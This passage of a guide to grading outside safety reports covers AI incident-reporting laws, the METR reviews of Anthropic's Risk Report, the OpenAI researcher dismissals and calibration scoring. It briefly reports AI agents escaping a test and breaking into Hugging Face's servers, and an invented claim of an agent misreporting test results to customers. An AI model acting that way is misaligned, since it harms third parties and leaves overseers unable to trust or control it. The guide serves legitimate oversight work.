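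When a check takes longer than planned, the team should tell the sender. A useful standard is California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for certain safety concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. Outside senders have no such right, but a monthly message takes little effort and may keep a worried sender from going to the press.

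These replies should leave out things such as other customers' data, instructions that would help an attacker, and any hint about which employee the company suspects of talking.

### Legal duties with deadlines

Companies must report some events to a government by a fixed deadline, and none of the laws below mentions a credibility grade. Legislators are still amending several of these laws, so a company needs a lawyer to confirm the current text.

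| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | New York State | 72 hours |
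| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | The EU AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

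The definitions are narrower than the names suggest. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that misreports test results to customers would not normally qualify.

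Serious incidents under the EU Act include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. "Indirectly" could cover a patient injured by software that an AI agent wrote. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general coding agent may not be one. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, so the company needs to check which dates now apply to its product.

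The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell users and other third parties how to report them. An intake team already does much of this work.

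### When does a company know?

When a deadline runs from "discovery" or "awareness", it is hard to tell whether a report from a stranger starts it. An anonymous message claiming that a model has caused a death could count as discovery of an incident or only as an allegation, and SB 53 does not define discovery. Longpre and colleagues mention Article 73 as one of the rules that make it more urgent to agree on which incidents are reportable.

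The wording of New York's RAISE Act affects when a company must report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 started the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. When the governor announced an amended version that December, her office described the period as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred, which leaves a company more time to investigate. Until its lawyers have confirmed which trigger applies, a company should plan for the earlier one.

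European data protection law has dealt with a similar problem for years. An organisation must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, which the European Data Protection Board's guidance interprets as being reasonably certain that a breach has happened. After a tip from an individual or a news outlet, the organisation may investigate for a short time before the 72 hours begin. This guidance does not bind anyone who interprets the AI laws, but it is a sensible model. Using it to excuse a slow investigation or an unread message would be risky.

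In a practical routine, the team notes when a report arrives and, before grading it, asks whether the company would have to report the claim if it were true. If the answer might be yes, a lawyer sees the report that day and the team counts the deadline from its arrival. The company need not wait for certainty, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one.

The invented message does not describe a reportable event, because claim (c) is a forecast and nobody has yet been hurt. That would change if the sender replied that a hospital's software had given a patient the wrong dose. The new claim would still come from an F source and might rate no better than a 3, but the lawyers should see it before the graders finish.

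### Judging claims about one's own company

Claim (b) is an accusation against the company, and everyone who grades it works there. They may own shares in the company, be fond of the people involved and believe that their colleagues are careful. Even if nobody lies, a slightly stricter standard of proof or a convenient choice of words is enough to bias the result in the company's favour.

A dispute over Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how small such a choice can be. The report, published in August, assessed dangers from the company's own models, including the risk that AI would greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, according to the public version, AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had written the threshold for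 this kind of acceleration in its safety policy, had updated it since its previous report, and was now judging whether it had reached it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

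METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was not false, because it matched Anthropic's central estimate. It told readers which side of the threshold Anthropic placed its models on, but not how close they were to it.

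A second METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published the same day and drew on eleven weeks of access and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

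Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

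Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the August report for revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But a company that wants to be open can still round a doubtful figure in its own favour. A safety team would face the same temptation if its rerun produced a failure rate just below the threshold for withdrawal. It should publish or circulate the range for the failure rate together with the threshold, and let someone with no stake in the product decide whether the result falls above or below it.

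### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A conflict of interest can also affect which reports exist. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

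The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals were for a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

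Both sides agree that the dismissals happened, but neither account of the reason deserves better than a 3 from an outsider. Each side has a motive to favor its own account, and the documents that could settle the matter are not public. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer.

The consequences for intake are the same whoever is right. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff at any company believe they could be fired for speaking to an outsider, fewer will do so, and more of those who do will hide their names. A safety team would then receive more reports like claim (b), in which an unnamed sender relays an unnamed employee's account. The team should also be slower to treat silence from its own staff as a sign that nothing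 is wrong.

### Who else could grade the report?

The easiest remedy is to give the work to people outside the product line. A grader who reports to the company's legal department or a board committee has no release date to protect and can still search the logs and bug reports. This arrangement suits routine reports and can start the same day. However, the grader still works for the company and may own its shares.

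Outside reviewers are more independent, but the company decides what they see. METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November studies, METR had far more access and the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, so that readers would at least know where evidence was missing.

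Reviewers have interests of their own. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their consent for future reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

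Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, expected the company to update the public version, and released both its original review and a revised one. Such reviews take too long to do for every incoming message. A company could reserve them for accusations against senior managers and for a sample of the reports its own staff have closed.

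People can report concerns to regulators without the company's consent. In November 2025 the EU AI Office opened a whistleblower tool through which people who work with an AI provider can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. Since August 2026, the EU's rules against retaliation have also covered people who report breaches of the Act. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A regulator may be able to demand documents that an invited reviewer never sees. Mowshowitz similarly supports a congressional subpoena for the unredacted METR report.

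These channels are limited. A regulator checks whether someone broke the law, but a company can ignore a dangerous fault without breaking any law. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who reports to one may have less protection than they expect.

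For the invented report, the product team can run the test of claim (a) as long as someone outside the team defines failure and sees the raw results. Claim (b) should go to a grader who answers to the board, with an outside reviewer if the bug reports suggest that senior managers knew. The reply to the sender should also include the addresses of the regulators' channels, because the employee behind claim (b) may prefer to use one.

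## Checking the grades against what turned out to be true

A safety team that never compares its grades with what turned out to be true can't tell good judgement from luck. Asking experienced colleagues to reread old files is a poor substitute. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) warn in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that experts who rely on such reviews alone often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

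### What to log

Before the check begins, the team should write down a probability for each claim, define what will count as true, and set a date for deciding. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of Communist intentions and judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect" (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). The committee admitted that it had worded some judgements so cautiously that it had left itself a wide margin of error.

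The team could agree to count claim (a) in the invented report as true if the current agent's rate of false test reports is between 20% and 40%. Whoever decides the outcome shouldn't see the earlier probability, because someone who knows the team said 10% may hesitate to call a borderline result true.

The log should keep every estimate, with its date. The estimate for claim (a) was 10% when the message arrived and 30% after the team had studied the sender's sessions. Scoring both early and later estimates across many reports would show whether that extra work usually improves them.

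### Calibration and the Brier score

A team is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% turn out to be true, about 10% of those it puts at 10%, and so on. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are ten invented reports:

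| Report | Grade | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| 2 | B2 | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| 3 | C2 | 80% | False | 0.64 |
| 4 | F3 | 30% | True | 0.49 |
| 5 | F3 | 30% | False | 0.09 |
| 6 | C3 | 30% | False | 0.09 |
| 7 | F4 | 10% | False | 0.01 |
| 8 | F5 | 10% | False | 0.01 |
| 9 | E4 | 10% | False | 0.01 |
| 10 | F6 | 10% | False | 0.01 |

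The squared errors add up to 1.43, so the Brier score is 0.143. Three of the ten claims were true, so a grader who wrote 30% beside every report would have scored 0.21.

That grader would also have been perfectly calibrated, yet no help in choosing which report to check first. It is therefore useful to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

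Variance is the score from giving every report the same probability, the overall share of true claims, and here it is 0.210. Discrimination, here 0.077, measures how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones. Calibration error, here 0.010, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that were true. The total score is 0.210 − 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.143.

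Ten reports are far too few to judge a team by. Even with 50 claims, each given a 70% chance of being true, chance alone could move the share that prove true by 13 percentage points in either direction.

### What Canadian analysts achieved

Analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit gave their forecasts probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10, such as a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011, using outside experts to establish what had happened.

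The analysts did very well. About 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always using the overall share of events that occurred as the forecast. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones did. The scores exclude about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were too ambiguous to settle, but including those forecasts with partial marks raised the Brier score to only 0.090.

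The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened even more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened even less often. Their stated probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes then moved each forecast to a more extreme value, for example from 75% to 90%, which cut the average error to about 5 points.

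A safety team shouldn't copy that adjustment. It was fitted to the same forecasts it improved, and it turned every 10% into 0%, which would be dangerous for claims about a catastrophe. Graders at an AI company may also be overconfident where the Canadians were too cautious. They can find out only from their own log.

### The reports nobody checked

The team often learns whether a report about an AI model was true only if somebody investigates, and it investigates the reports it already believes might be true. If it wrongly dismisses a report, the mistake won't appear in the log. Forecasts about wars are easier to check because events usually show whether they were right, whether or not anyone acted on them.

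Suppose report 7 in the table was true, but the team never checked it and entered it as false. Its squared error should be 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the team's score should be 0.223 instead of 0.143. Leaving unchecked reports out of the log is more honest, but then the score covers only the claims the team took seriously.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search large collections for documents they must give to the other side. They use an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which a court found the test reasonable and proportional.

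A safety team can do the same with its rejected reports. If it has rejected 1,200, it can pick 60 at random and check them as thoroughly as if it had believed them. If three of the 60 (5%) prove real, this suggests that the team missed about 60 real reports among the 1,200. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or about 12 to 167 missed reports.

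| Rejects checked | Proved real | Best estimate of real reports among 1,200 rejects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 60 | 12 to 167 |
| 300 | 15 | 60 | 34 to 97 |

Suppose the team had also investigated 300 other reports and confirmed 90. It would have caught 90 of about 150 real reports, or 60%, but the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 88%. Even if none of the 60 sampled reports had turned out to be real, the team could still have missed up to about 58 real reports.

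Legal reviewers get similarly wide ranges from much larger samples. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, finding three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 gives an estimate of 60 to 810 relevant documents in the discard pile.

Sixty full checks are a lot of work, but the team could finish them in a year by doing five a month. It could sample more heavily from rejects that alleged serious harm, as long as it calculates the results for each group separately. In a Brier score for all reports, each of the 60 sampled rejects should count 20 times because it represents 20 rejected reports.

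Reviewers who know that every report in a sample has already been rejected may be inclined to reject them again. ACEDS lists this as a source of bias in legal reviews. To reduce this bias, the team can mix the sampled rejects with reports it accepted and hide the earlier grades.

Mistakes found in a review also need follow-up, as the FBI's experience shows. In 2017 it reviewed terrorism-related tips whose assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016. According to the US Justice Department's inspector general, the review found deficiencies in 6% of the assessments. That figure counts poor handling, so it doesn't show how many of the threats were real. The Daily Herald reported that many of the mishandled tips then got no follow-up for more than a year, until the inspector general asked about them. The FBI then reassessed them and opened investigations in some cases. Each sampled reject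 that proves real therefore needs a named person to follow it up by a deadline.

### Two graders who can't see each other's marks

Outcomes can take months to become known, but a team can measure within a week whether its graders agree. Two people grade the same reports without seeing each other's grades, and the team compares the results before the two graders discuss them.

The plain percentage of matching grades is misleading when one grade is very common. Suppose each grader marks 70% of claims 3 and the other 30% 4. If they handed out these numbers at random, they would still agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

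kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 79% of claims, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Weighted kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 5. The team should leave F and 6 out of weighted kappa and count disagreements over them separately, because they aren't part of the ranking.

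The best evidence on agreement between graders comes from a related task, grading whole intelligence reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires American analysts to meet the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), such as describing the quality of their sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) tested whether different people apply these standards consistently.

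In Marcoci and colleagues' first experiment, 41 postgraduate students used a rating scale based on the directive to score 27 reports, with three students per report. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ because the reports differ and close to 0 when they differ because the raters do. The students' agreement was 0.29, which is poor. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent up to 45 minutes in small groups, grading a practice report and agreeing on a score. Their agreement was 0.61, which is usually considered good.

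The training probably helped, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, running from −0.33 to 0.65 without training and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it. The second experiment also used the reports that the first group had agreed on least, so some improvement was likely even without training.

In a later, larger test of the same scale, 15 trained raters scored 64 reports. Agreement was 0.37 for single raters, 0.61 for averages of three and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping one unclear criterion, on the use of charts and images, raised agreement for averages of three about as much as doubling the number of raters. A safety team that gets a low kappa should therefore look for a badly worded criterion before it hires more graders.

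None of these raters used the Admiralty Code, but the students' practice session would be easy to copy. Each quarter, two graders could work through five old reports together and then grade 30 more separately to see how often they agree, though high agreement would not prove that their grades were right.

### Following the rules, being right and being useful

Riehle, a former US counterintelligence analyst, separates three tests of an intelligence report: whether it met the standards, whether it was accurate and whether it affected a decision. American evaluators mostly apply the first. At ODNI, two graders score a report separately and agree on a result, which a third person reviews. They normally leave accuracy out because it is so hard to determine.

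A report can pass two of the tests and fail the third. In October 1990, American analysts forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and would probably break up, with severe ethnic conflict. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991. The estimate was clear and accurate but had little effect on policy. Riehle cites research that found that officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, that two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and that the estimate said the United States could do little. An intake team can avoid the last of these problems by naming a possible action beside each serious claim.

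A warning's accuracy can also be hard to judge if people acted on it. If the company responds to claim (c) by persuading hospital suppliers to add a test, and no patient is harmed, the forecast will look false. The team should log it as "prevented or unknown" and score the parts it can still check, such as whether any hospital ran the agent's code. Whenever engineers fix a reported flaw, the team should also keep a copy of the old version so that someone can still check whether the report was true.

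### Signs that the grading has stopped working

Some problems show up in the log before many outcomes are known. If most reports have the same pair of grades, as with the Army's B2 habit, a second person should regrade 20 of them without seeing the first grades. If the new grades vary more, the first grader was probably writing the usual pair without much thought.

Many senders write only once, so a large number of permanent Fs is normal. The team should worry if a sender with five checked reports still has an F, because it means nobody has used the results to update the grade.

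Grades that never change a decision are a waste of time. To check this, a manager could read 50 raw messages, write down what they would do about each, then see the grades and decide again. If all 50 decisions stay the same, either the manager ignores the grades or the grades add nothing to the messages.

### How a source leaves F

A source leaves F when the team has checked enough of its reports to say something about its record. If all *n* checked reports were true, the team can be 95% confident that the source's long-run rate is at least 0.05^(1/*n*). The US Army's criteria give no numbers, so the letters below are only suggestions:

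| Reports checked | Proved true | Long-run rate is at least (95% confidence) | Suggested letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | C, provisionally |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | B |
| 10 | 5 | 22% | C |
| 10 | 9 | 61% | B |
| 14 | 14 | 81% | A, if nothing else raises doubts |

Under the official wording, a source needs only one true report to get a C. But even if all its reports are true, it takes at least five to show that the source is right more often than not. By the same reasoning, five false reports out of five would justify an E.

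These figures are reliable only if the checked reports are typical of what the source sends. If the team checks only a source's most convincing messages, its record will look too good, which is another reason to sample the rejected reports. Three messages about one flaw count as one report. Records also go out of date, so the team could give results more than two years old half the weight of recent ones.

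If claim (a) proves true, the sender of the invented message gets a provisional C for claims about this agent's behaviour. The employee behind claim (b) stays at F, because a correct count of test failures is not evidence that this person knew what managers had been told.
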